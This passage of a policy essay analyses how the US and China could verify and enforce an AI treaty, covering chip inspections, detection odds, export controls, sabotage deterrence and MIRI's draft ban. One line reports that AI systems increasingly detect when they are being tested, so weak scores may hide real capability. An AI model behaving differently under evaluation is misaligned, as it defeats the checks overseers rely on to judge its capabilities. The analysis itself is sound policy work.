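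Lucid Computing, a startup, is installing its verification tools on two servers with 16 NVIDIA H100 chips in a working European cluster. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month trial to check where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they are running. A government-funded research institute will try to defeat the system, and Lucid won't see its test plan in advance. The results will be public even if the system fails. The independent testing and public results make the trial more informative than an ordinary product demonstration, but Lucid says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", and nobody has worked out how to scale it from 16 chips to 100,000.

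According to Lucid, Amodo's survey of verification research found good progress on the underlying algorithms but little on turning them into secure, working systems. IFP wants government and industry to form a consortium to build test clusters and a fully verifiable data centre, and to offer prizes for defeating verification systems. A good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, very little compared with what AI companies spend on computing.

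Governments could check a good deal now if they accepted intrusive inspections, and might be able to check it less intrusively in a few years. Researchers disagree about how much governments could verify before the technical methods are finished, but their views are compatible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, makes pessimistic assumptions and still finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, though some would need major investment first. Scher and Thiergart say that most of their technical methods need years of development, but that physical access can often substitute for them. Baker and colleagues expect that methods based on chips and sensors could still be circumvented until research advances.

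The table applies this to the duties an AI treaty might contain.

| Duty | What the other side must observe | What it could use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declare all advanced chips | Their number and location | Inspectors, factory records and satellites |
| Report incidents | Incidents a developer has kept quiet | Resident evaluators and whistleblowers |
| Halt large training runs | Idle chips, or chips that only serve customers | Intrusive inspections, perhaps data-centre shutdowns |
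| Keep training runs below a ceiling | The size of every run | Inspectors with wide access, and prototype tools |
| Wait before using a new model for research | Which model a company's own researchers are using | Resident evaluators and prototype tools |
| Stop certain research | What people and AI systems are working on | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence |

A complete halt to training is the easiest limit to check, because inspectors can see that a data centre is switched off without learning anything about its software. IFP warns that without better verification tools, an agreement to pace AI could turn into a pause. The leader would lose more from a halt than from any other duty, so better verification could make a treaty more acceptable to Washington even if it didn't make Beijing any more trustworthy.

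### Why research is harder to check

A treaty that limited only computing power would still let developers improve their algorithms. Scher's paper examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on some of this research, and cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these techniques with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight of these chips fit in one server and draw about as much power as a few electric ovens. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

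Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a big one, so a researcher with a promising technique eventually has to test it at scale, and will probably want to use it in a large training run. Inspectors could review the code for every large run on declared chips and look for new methods. They might miss the original research, but they could stop a violator from using it where it would have the most effect.

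The number of people to watch is also fairly small. Scher estimates that tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI. If such research became a crime, he expects total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. Some secret government research would probably continue, since a government wouldn't prosecute scientists for work it had ordered.

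AI systems that do research will make these checks harder. A government could staff a secret project with copies of a capable model instead of people who might defect or talk to a journalist. If automation reduced the project from 500 insiders to 50, its chance of exposure in the example above would fall from 39% to 5% per quarter. A treaty also can't make people who have worked on AI forget the algorithms they know.

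Scher lists 28 possible checks but is unsure whether they would be enough. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because automated researchers could run there and do experiments unobserved. Unexpected progress in a country's public models could be a warning sign. But AI systems can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a poor score doesn't prove a model is weak.

### Why a state may refuse to be inspected

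In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom prove that they aren't cheating by letting inspectors look wherever they like. Two rivals that arm against each other often end up in much the same position as before, only poorer, so both should prefer a deal. People usually explain the lack of deals by the fear of secret cheating, which such inspections could remove.

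Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors see more than what they came to check. A visit to a military base may confirm that it has no banned missiles but also show how to attack it. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more inspection than a state can safely allow. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

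In one mathematical model, a deal is always possible if inspection reveals nothing except whether a state is cheating. This holds even if cheating would bring a decisive advantage and the other side could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, a state that catches its rival cheating is no worse off than it would have been without a deal, and until then both have saved the cost of an arms race. On this view, two governments don't need to trust each other's intentions to make an AI treaty, but they do need a way to inspect each other without exposing other secrets.

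Several historical cases fit the theory. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein feared that visits to his palaces would help the United States overthrow him, and American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons. In the 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because inspectors would have seen how few supplies it had. The naval treaties avoided the problem because they needed no inspectors.

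Negotiators of the INF Treaty on missiles found a way to check compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. It later devised a sensor for the exit of a Soviet missile factory that could detect whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The United States accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

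The table applies the trade-off to AI with invented numbers. Suppose a rival will comply only if it faces at least a 70% chance of being caught cheating within a year, and the leader will accept inspections only if they shorten its lead by no more than half a month.

| Inspection | Chance of catching a violation within a year | Lead lost through leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence only | 40% | None |
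| Counting chips and measuring power | 60% | 0.1 months |
| Reading training code | 95% | 2 months |
| Checking random records in a sealed facility | 80% | 0.3 months |

With only the first three methods, no deal is possible, because the two safe ones are too weak and the strong one reveals too much. The sealed facility makes a deal possible, even though it catches fewer violations than reading the code. This is the best argument for funding privacy-preserving checks before anyone negotiates a treaty.

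A leader usually has more AI secrets to lose. If American and Chinese inspectors read each other's code, China would probably learn more that it could use. Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep useful details from competitors, so it would surely be wary of Chinese inspectors.

But China has other secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for a state that controls its press and keeps sensitive work in military or government buildings. As Britain did, China might also want to hide weaknesses, including how few advanced chips it has and how it obtained some of them. The United States would probably lose more from inspections of code, and China might lose more from a chip count. Each side therefore has something to trade, but also a reason to demand the kind of inspection the other likes least.

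AI's civilian uses make inspections more sensitive for both sides. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies the dilemma states face when they want to limit a technology's military uses but keep its valuable civilian ones. A data centre that trains a frontier model may also hold hospital records or a bank's accounts. An inspector who needed to see everything to find a forbidden training run would see those records too.

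Some Chinese scholars are interested in privacy-preserving checks. Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who are American, Chinese and European, discuss checks based on oversight, mathematical proof and computing infrastructure, and ask how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has committed to any of this.

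Even perfect privacy-preserving checks would protect secrets only in data centres that a state has declared. To be sure that no undeclared ones exist, inspectors may have to enter military bases and intelligence buildings, where a state has the strongest reasons to keep them out. The parties might settle for a few such visits a year, each based on strong suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections of any site, but none has ever done so.

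### How soon would someone notice?

Detection helps only if it comes before the violator gets what it wanted. Suppose three independent channels, such as satellites, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, each have a 20% chance per quarter of finding a hidden project. The chance that all three miss it in one quarter is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore about 74% within six months and 93% within a year.

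In practice, the channels may fail together, either because all three depend on the same informant or because tight security defeats them all. The table compares independent channels with two less favourable cases. In one, the three always succeed or fail together, so they are no better than a single channel. In the other, there is a 30% chance that the project is so well hidden that none of them can ever find it.

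| Time since the project began | Independent channels | Channels that succeed or fail together | 30% chance that all are blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 49% | 20% | 34% |
| 6 months | 74% | 36% | 52% |
| 12 months | 93% | 59% | 65% |

In the last case, the chance of detection never rises above 70%, however long the search lasts. A fourth channel that missed the same things would only raise the chance to that limit sooner. A government that already uses three kinds of espionage would do better to spend its money on a different kind of channel, such as a chip count.

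How long a violator needs to catch up depends on the size of the leader's lead. If the leader halted with a three-month lead and the rival secretly continued at full speed, the rival would catch up in three months, and even the independent channels would have detected the violation only about half the time. If the leader had a six-month lead and slowed to half speed, the rival would need a year, and the channels would have detected the violation 93% of the time. If the leader then needed three months to confirm the evidence and restart its own work, it would have to detect the violation within the first nine months of that year, and the chance of that is 87%.

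A brief violation may be over before anyone outside notices. If a developer ignored a 60-day waiting period and immediately used a new model for research, the three channels would have only a 36% chance of revealing the violation within that period. Governments would need records from inside the company to enforce such a rule, although they could examine them afterwards.

Detection also becomes more urgent as computers improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which the world's computing power continues to grow. A country that cheats later in the pause has more computing power, so it reaches the frozen frontier sooner and leaves the other country less time to react. Suppose a secret project would take a year if it began at the start of a pause, and that its speed depends only on computing power, which doubles every nine months. A project begun nine months into the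 pause would take six months, and the probability that the independent channels would find it in time would fall from 93% to 74%. A project begun after 18 months would take three months, and the probability would be 49%. A long pause would therefore need steadily better monitoring or a limit on new chips. In Gan's model, cheaper monitoring also helps an agreement last longer.

The search will produce false alarms too. If each of the three channels has a 2% chance per quarter of reporting a project that doesn't exist, the chance that a fully compliant country faces at least one false alarm in a year is just over 21%. If a government believes there is a 10% chance that its rival has a hidden project, and one or more channels raise an alarm in a given quarter, that chance rises only to about 48%. The government would have enough reason to demand an explanation, but the alarm alone would be a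 poor reason to abandon the treaty.

The government could wait until at least two channels raised an alarm in the same quarter. The chance that the project was real would then be about 91%. But only 36% of real projects would trigger alarms on two channels in the same quarter within a year, while 93% would trigger at least one alarm. A leader with a short lead could lose it while waiting for the second alarm.

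Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the parties should agree beforehand how to investigate an alarm. An unexplained mismatch in a data centre's records might mean cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. The treaty would soon collapse if every fault counted as a violation, but the checks would deter nobody if a party could blame every violation on a fault. He proposes that the accused party disclose more and more until both sides can tell what caused the mismatch. A party that cheats in secret is at a disadvantage because inspectors need to catch it only once.

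## What could bring in a rival that refuses, or punish one that cheats?

Good inspectors may catch a state cheating, but they can't make it stop, and they can't inspect a state that never joined. Getting a rival to join a treaty and getting it to comply are separate problems, and a measure that solves one can make the other worse.

### Joining and complying

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats without getting caught and suffers a penalty of L if the others catch it. If p is the chance of getting caught, its average gain from cheating is (1 − p) × G − p × L. The state loses on average when p is greater than G/(G + L). With a gain of 60 and a penalty of 40, the others need more than a 60% chance of catching the state to make cheating a losing choice. Raising the penalty to 60 lowers this threshold to 50%.

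A harsh penalty for cheating can deter even a state that means to comply, because it might be falsely accused. Suppose membership is worth 15 to an honest rival and staying out is worth 5, but each member has a 20% chance of being penalized on a false accusation. With a penalty of 40, this risk reduces the value of membership by an average of 8, to 7, and the rival joins. With a penalty of 60, the value falls to 3 and the rival stays out. If inspectors halve the chance of a false accusation, membership at the harsher penalty is worth 9 and the rival joins again.

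False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a state that may suffer the penalty anyway has less to lose by cheating. With this effect included, a penalty of 60 deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 60%, or above 55% if inspectors halve the false accusations. A harsher penalty deters more cheating but may drive away honest members. Better detection helps both to deter cheating and to keep honest members, as long as inspectors get better at clearing the innocent as well as catching the guilty.

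Inspectors can improve detection, but they cost money and may learn secrets. In the main example of Gan's model, two countries can sustain a pause in AI development for about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain it for about 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, they never start the pause.

The formula also assumes that a cheater loses its gain when caught. In AI, it might keep the model it trained in secret, or at least what it learned. If it keeps the whole gain of 60 and has a 60% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed 100 to deter cheating. An honest rival would risk a penalty that large only if its chance of being wrongly punished were below 10%.

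Governments can increase the benefits of membership, make staying out less attractive or penalise cheating. The table shows which of these each instrument does and how well it works on each side.

| Instrument | What it changes | Effect on China | Effect on the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling trade | Makes staying out worse | Strong, but costly to both sides | Strong, because China can retaliate |
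| Export controls | Make staying out worse, if joining brings relief | Strong while China needs foreign chips | None |
| Shared access to AI | Makes membership better | Moderate | Slight |
| Trade limits on holdouts | Make staying out worse | Weaker than on smaller states | Depends on whether large markets join in |
| Suspending one's own compliance | Penalises cheating | Strong if the leader can restart quickly | Strong only if China is close behind |
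| Sabotage | Makes staying out worse and penalises cheating | Strong but dangerous | Strong but dangerous |

### Threatening to throttle China

In October, Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed a way to make staying out worse for a rival. The United States would be ready to throttle China, and would use that threat to get China to join it in slowing AI development. It could throttle trade in general or only the chips and computing power that AI needs. Both men would prefer cooperation, and had argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that the rational American response to China's progress was to collaborate with China.

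In the worked example, the threat of throttling could bring a rival into the deal. At a 30% risk of catastrophe, a rival that thinks it has an even chance of winning values the race at 38.5 and a deal that preserves the leader's lead at 33.25, so it refuses the deal. If throttling would cut its chance of winning to 40%, the race would be worth only 32.2 to it, and it would accept.

But throttling also makes the race more attractive to the leader. At 80% odds of winning, the leader values the race at 57.4 and the same deal at 61.75. If throttling raised those odds to 90%, the race would be worth 63.7, and the leader would refuse the deal that the threat was meant to secure. The threat leads to a treaty only if Washington still prefers the treaty to carrying out the threat.

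Beijing also has to believe that the throttling would end once it agreed. That may be hard, since the Chinese experts Qi interviewed already suspect that Americans who support a slowdown want to contain China.

A broad trade threat would be expensive to carry out. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in lost sales over ten years. That is about $100 billion a year, in an economy that produces over $30 trillion. A government that feared a catastrophe could accept this loss, but some Americans would lose far more than others. In autumn 2025, farmers were missing out on billions of dollars of soybean sales to China as trade talks stalled, according to a Reuters report quoted in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

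Trade pressure clearly works on the leader, the United States, as well. During the 2025 trade war, China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals that makers of cars and weapons need for magnets. The two governments later rolled back many of their measures. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting the truce. That fear has limits, since the administration tightened controls in November 2026, days before a summit.

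This makes trade a poor way to force China into a treaty, though it may work better for holding both sides to one. A government that gives in to a threat looks weak at home. But once both have signed, each risks losing exports if it cheats, and the other can point to a broken promise when it retaliates.

### Export controls after November 2026

The United States already restricts China's access to computing power, though its policy has changed direction several times. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some AI chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it allowed sales of a better Nvidia chip, the H200, for 25%. The next month it began to judge export licence applications for such chips case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them. According to AsiaOne, the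 H200 was still the best chip that China could buy under licence in late November 2026.

Chinese companies could get round the limits by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. The newest rule from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, is meant to prevent this. Since November 19, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world has needed a licence if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

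Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the controls use. That is about 760 H200 chips, well below the few thousand that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale development. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across them. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence.

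The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies there. It formally abolishes most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including the control category for model weights. The government will accept comments until January 19 and could still revise the rule.

#### Do the controls work?

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. Under a deal-making policy, Chinese companies would rent computing power from American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington would stop smuggling and unregulated renting and also withdraw the H200 licences, which the November rule left in place.

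| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking struggles | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These are only scenarios, but they suggest that strict controls would matter a great deal in 2027 and that their later effect would depend on Chinese factories. Rhodium Group expects something in between, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and Trump's advisers disagree. Enforcement has also been slow. On November 23, after months of delay, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

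During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, working from 1949 through a committee called CoCom. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. But the Soviet Union still got many restricted products through smuggling, spying and third countries. In 1987 American analysts found that Japanese and Norwegian companies had sold it machinery for making quieter submarine propellers.

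*Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy couldn't make good use of the technology it obtained. Chinese companies can, so controls may delay China less. CoCom's lists also kept growing, which annoyed allies and made enforcement harder. The Netherlands and Japan would have to keep giving up sales, and Bauerle Danzman doubts they will while Washington sells exemptions of its own. Even so, a delay much shorter than two years would be valuable in AI, where the American lead is probably a matter of months.

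#### Relief as a concession

Controls give China a reason to join a treaty only if joining would loosen them. Suppose they lower China's payoff by 10 whether it joins or not. With a penalty of 40, its payoff from joining falls from 7 to −3 and its payoff from staying out falls from 5 to −5, so joining is still better by 2. If joining ended the controls, it would be better by 12, and China would join even at the harsher penalty.

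Rhodium Group's scenarios give a rough idea of how much relief the United States could offer. If American computing power in 2030 is set at 100, switching from strict controls to the deal-making policy would more than triple China's, from about 6 to 20, if its chipmakers struggle. If they succeed, the switch would raise it by only about two thirds, from 20 to 33. American officials should therefore make the offer soon if they think Chinese chipmakers are improving fast.

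Chinese leaders may not value even a generous offer of chips. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the Trump administration was giving China access to chips for little in return and that China didn't want them anyway. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own supply, and in 2025 China's internet regulator told companies not to buy Nvidia chips. But Chinese companies have rented American chips abroad, so the developers probably want them more than their government does. Washington also weakened its position by taking a share of revenue for access it might have exchanged for safety commitments.

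Relief could also make a treaty harder to enforce. In Gan's main example, a rival six months behind depends heavily on learning from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up once the leader pauses. If the rival had as much computing power as the leader but no help from the leader's research, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Chips offered to persuade China to join would therefore give the United States less time to respond to a violation. A smaller concession, such as more H200s without Nvidia's best chips, would reduce this problem but give China less reason to sign.

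The controls put no pressure on American developers. But the United States depends on chips from Taiwanese factories that use Dutch machines. Taiwan or the Netherlands could in theory restrict supplies if the United States broke a treaty, though neither has shown any sign of wanting to.

### Shared benefits and closed markets

A treaty could also attract members by giving them access to AI. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If those incentives fail, the draft allows economic sanctions.

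Offering members access to AI should appeal to the many governments that asked the UN's Global Dialogue for help with AI skills and infrastructure. It would offer less to China, whose models are already only a few months behind the best American ones. The United States would gain least, because its own companies would have built the AI being shared. To attract the United States, other members would have to offer something it lacks, such as better protection from theft or a real limit on Chinese AI development.

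Sharing technology can also help a rival that cheats. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Access to a powerful model would help a rival distil it into a model of its own, and a rival that owned advanced chips could keep them after leaving the treaty.

Renting out computing power is safer than selling chips because the owner can cut off a customer within hours. A treaty could adapt Rhodium Group's deal-making scenario, in which Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers. The rental would make membership more valuable, and the other side could suspend it as a penalty and later restore it. If inspectors cleared an innocent member quickly enough to halve its loss, the member would lose 30 instead of 60, and membership in the first example would be worth 9 instead of 3. A guilty member would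 still lose the full 60.

China would have good reasons to hesitate, because it would depend on American companies for its computing power and those companies might learn what its developers were doing. The Chinese government has told its companies not to buy Nvidia chips, so it would probably not let them train their best models on rented ones.

Members could also restrict trade with countries that stay out, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. An AI treaty might bar holdouts from buying advanced chips or renting large amounts of computing power. This would seriously threaten a country with no chip industry, but it would add little pressure on China beyond the controls it already faces. China might care more if members also stopped buying Chinese AI services.

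Trade limits could in principle work on the United States as well. American AI companies sell worldwide, and a group that included the European Union and Japan could close large markets to developers whose government refused to join. But the United States would probably retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American technology companies. The countries closing their markets would also put their own supply of chips and models at risk.

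### Going back to racing

The simplest penalty for cheating is for the other side to stop complying as well. This is the only penalty in Gan's model. In its main example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1 from a mutual race, 3.2 from racing alone and 0.6 from waiting while the other races. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it isn't caught in time, and loses 1.5 if the other side catches it and starts racing again. Under the model's formula, the chance of detection must be at least about 32% to deter cheating.

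This is encouraging, but cheating would still succeed 68% of the time. The treaty would hold only because a government that weighed the odds would expect to gain nothing by cheating. A leader that feared defeat above all else would want far better protection.

Each side must also believe that the other would start racing again if it cheated. In Gan's main example, each side would, because it values a mutual race more than waiting. But when Gan assumes that a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather wait than race alongside a cheating rival. The rival then has no reason to believe the leader's threat, and no amount of monitoring can deter it. So fear of catastrophe, which gives governments a reason to sign a treaty, can also leave them unable to enforce it if the fear is too great. The threat becomes believable after about six months, once safety research during the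 pause has made a race less dangerous.

The leader also has to restart quickly. In Gan's model, a one-month delay in responding shortens the agreement's life from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month delay shortens it to 10.9. A leader that joined a pause would therefore need to keep its staff, chips and plans ready. Its rival might reasonably see this as preparation for cheating.

The threat of suspending the deal can deter both sides from cheating. Suppose, in the worked example, that both governments put the leader's odds of winning the race at 80%, the risk of racing is 30%, and the deal preserves the lead. If the only penalty is a return to the race, the leader complies when its chance of getting caught cheating is at least 65%, and the rival complies when its chance is at least 73%.

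The leader has reason to fear a race because the rival still has a one-in-five chance of winning and a mutual race could end in catastrophe. If the leader became certain of winning, it would value the race at 70 and have no reason to keep the deal. China would then need another way to punish an American violation.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, describe a threat that doesn't require a treaty. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's project if the project looks likely to produce AI that would dominate other countries. They think the state would do this whether it expected the rival to keep control of the AI or lose it, since either would threaten the state's survival.

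Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. A state would start by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often and, if that didn't work, openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply. A missile strike would come later, though they think one would probably be unnecessary. The most severe steps are attacks on many data centres and threats against things unrelated to AI.

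They argue that this is already the situation between the great powers, because attacking a huge data centre is much easier than protecting it. A state could bury the building, but construction would take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Leaders who understand this should expect a bid for dominance to fail, and so not attempt one.

The three also think treaties must be backed by force. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. The threat of sabotage would give states a reason to admit inspectors, who could show that a data centre was only running a chatbot. States could make the standoff safer by telling each other what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them.

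The best argument for MAIM is that it gives the trailing country a way to punish the leader. China can't deny the United States advanced chips, but it might be able to sabotage an American training run. If the American lead is three months, a three-month delay would erase it. The same delay to Chinese developers would leave them six months behind instead of three, but it wouldn't change who is ahead.

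#### Would anyone know when to strike?

During the Cold War each side could see a missile launch, but a bid for AI dominance might look like ordinary work. The decisive step could be a better algorithm running on chips that served customers the week before, and sabotage would achieve nothing if it came too late. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it.

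A government could also attack by mistake. In the example of false alarms among monitoring channels, a single alarm raised the chance that a rival had a secret project to only about 48%. A government that attacked on that evidence would hit an innocent country slightly more than half the time. Unlike a mistaken cutoff of rented computing power, an attack on a power station can't be reversed.

Secrecy also weakens sabotage as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives a saboteur cover. But engineers who blame a failed run on a software fault will fix the fault and try again, and their government won't be deterred. To deter anyone, the attacker has to let its target know that the failure was deliberate, and the target may then retaliate.

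#### Escalation and delay

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that attacks on AI projects could lead to further military escalation. It also questions how vulnerable a large, well-funded, state-backed project would be to cyberattacks, and suggests that AI-driven surveillance may make secret sabotage harder. If cyberattacks and secret sabotage stop working, a state that wants to keep its threat credible must rely on open attacks and eventually on missiles, which is an extremely dangerous way for one nuclear power to enforce a limit on another's training runs.

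Sabotage may also fail to stop the work for long. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence would only slow AI progress, because better algorithms and hardware would keep it going. Past attacks on nuclear programmes had mixed results. The Stuxnet virus destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

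Supporters can fairly reply that delay is what a pacing treaty would aim for. *Against racing to AGI* itself accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides. But a treaty would slow them on agreed terms, while inspectors watched and safety researchers used the extra time. Sabotage would force developers to spend much of that time finding out what had broken, and would make them less willing to share what they knew about dangerous systems.

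The threat also gives the leader a reason to restrain itself that doesn't depend on its rival's promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that American AI development could provoke extreme preventive action if other countries believed it threatened them, even if the technology they feared proved impossible. The United States could try to show that it would never use powerful AI to threaten another nation's survival. That would be hard to prove if everyone were certain that only the United States would have such AI, though a combination of policies and technical breakthroughs might make the promise believable. Admitting some inspectors before China did would be a start, and it would reduce the American lead much less than a successful attack on a data centre would.

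## Which AI agreements have been proposed, and who must join before they bind?

Proposed AI agreements range from a worldwide ban on superintelligence to a modest exchange of technical advice. None of the main proposals would require the United States to stop while China continued. Some bind neither country until both have joined. Others begin with duties that place almost no burden on the leading country, or begin without it. A coalition of democracies comes closest to binding the leading country first, but it would slow American developers only as much as their lead allowed.

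### A ban led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. MIRI's researchers believe that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, so they want to stop everyone from building it until people know how to do so safely, which might take decades. They call the draft's numbers best guesses that would need further study.

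The draft has no article on when it would enter into force, but its drafters think any viable agreement would need both the United States and China as parties. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no other country did, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The leader therefore has to give up a great deal, but at the same time as its rival rather than first.

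| Training run, in computing operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report of code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

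By Epoch AI's rough estimates, training the American model Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computing as the draft would allow, and training the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 took about six times as much. American developers would therefore have to shrink their largest runs far more than Chinese ones. But both could keep using their existing models, and neither could train a much better one. The drafters list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, though in the short run the plan would more likely preserve that lead. China would then stay in second place for as long as the ban lasted, and Salib expects it to refuse that kind of deal.

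To enforce the ceiling, each country would have 120 days to bring every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small laboratory could run minor experiments unsupervised but would struggle to train a banned model.

The drafters cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations to train today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and someone with 16 chips could train it in a week without telling anyone. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach, host or publish research that the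 treaty prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

#### Two vetoes

An Executive Council governs the agreement by consensus, with only the United States and China as members at first. A technical body under it tracks chips and adjusts the limits. In an emergency its director can tighten a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

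Consensus protects each power from the other, but it also makes the agreement hard to enforce against either of them. A short-notice inspection needs the council's approval, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites. Either could also stop the council from finding it in violation. Baruch tried to deny the Soviet Union this kind of veto in 1946.

The drafters rely instead on permanent inspectors at declared data centres and on each country's own spies. They also let any party with credible evidence of a superintelligence project take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. The council reviews these actions only afterwards. Between the two powers, the draft ultimately depends on the same threat of sabotage as Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy, but it adds inspectors to reduce mistakes and rules to limit the damage.

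#### Why rivals might sign

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. MIRI imagines that one of the two AI powers is fairly sure superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. In that case, MIRI argues, the danger would matter more than old rivalries.

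The essay concedes that the danger from AI is less clear than that of an invasion and doesn't come from a hostile state. Another difference is that wartime allies armed each other, whereas this agreement would require each power to give up what it may regard as its best future weapon against the other. The comparison is most useful for judging how frightened both governments would have to be to agree.

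MIRI does not expect governments to sign the whole draft at once. Its *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route. Governments would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own country's chips and research. Next, they would set up secure channels, exchange information about their most important systems and warn each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to check them only after that. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 belongs to the second step, but the two governments have not announced the promise on cyberattacks or any advance notice of training runs.

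#### How the drafters think it could fail

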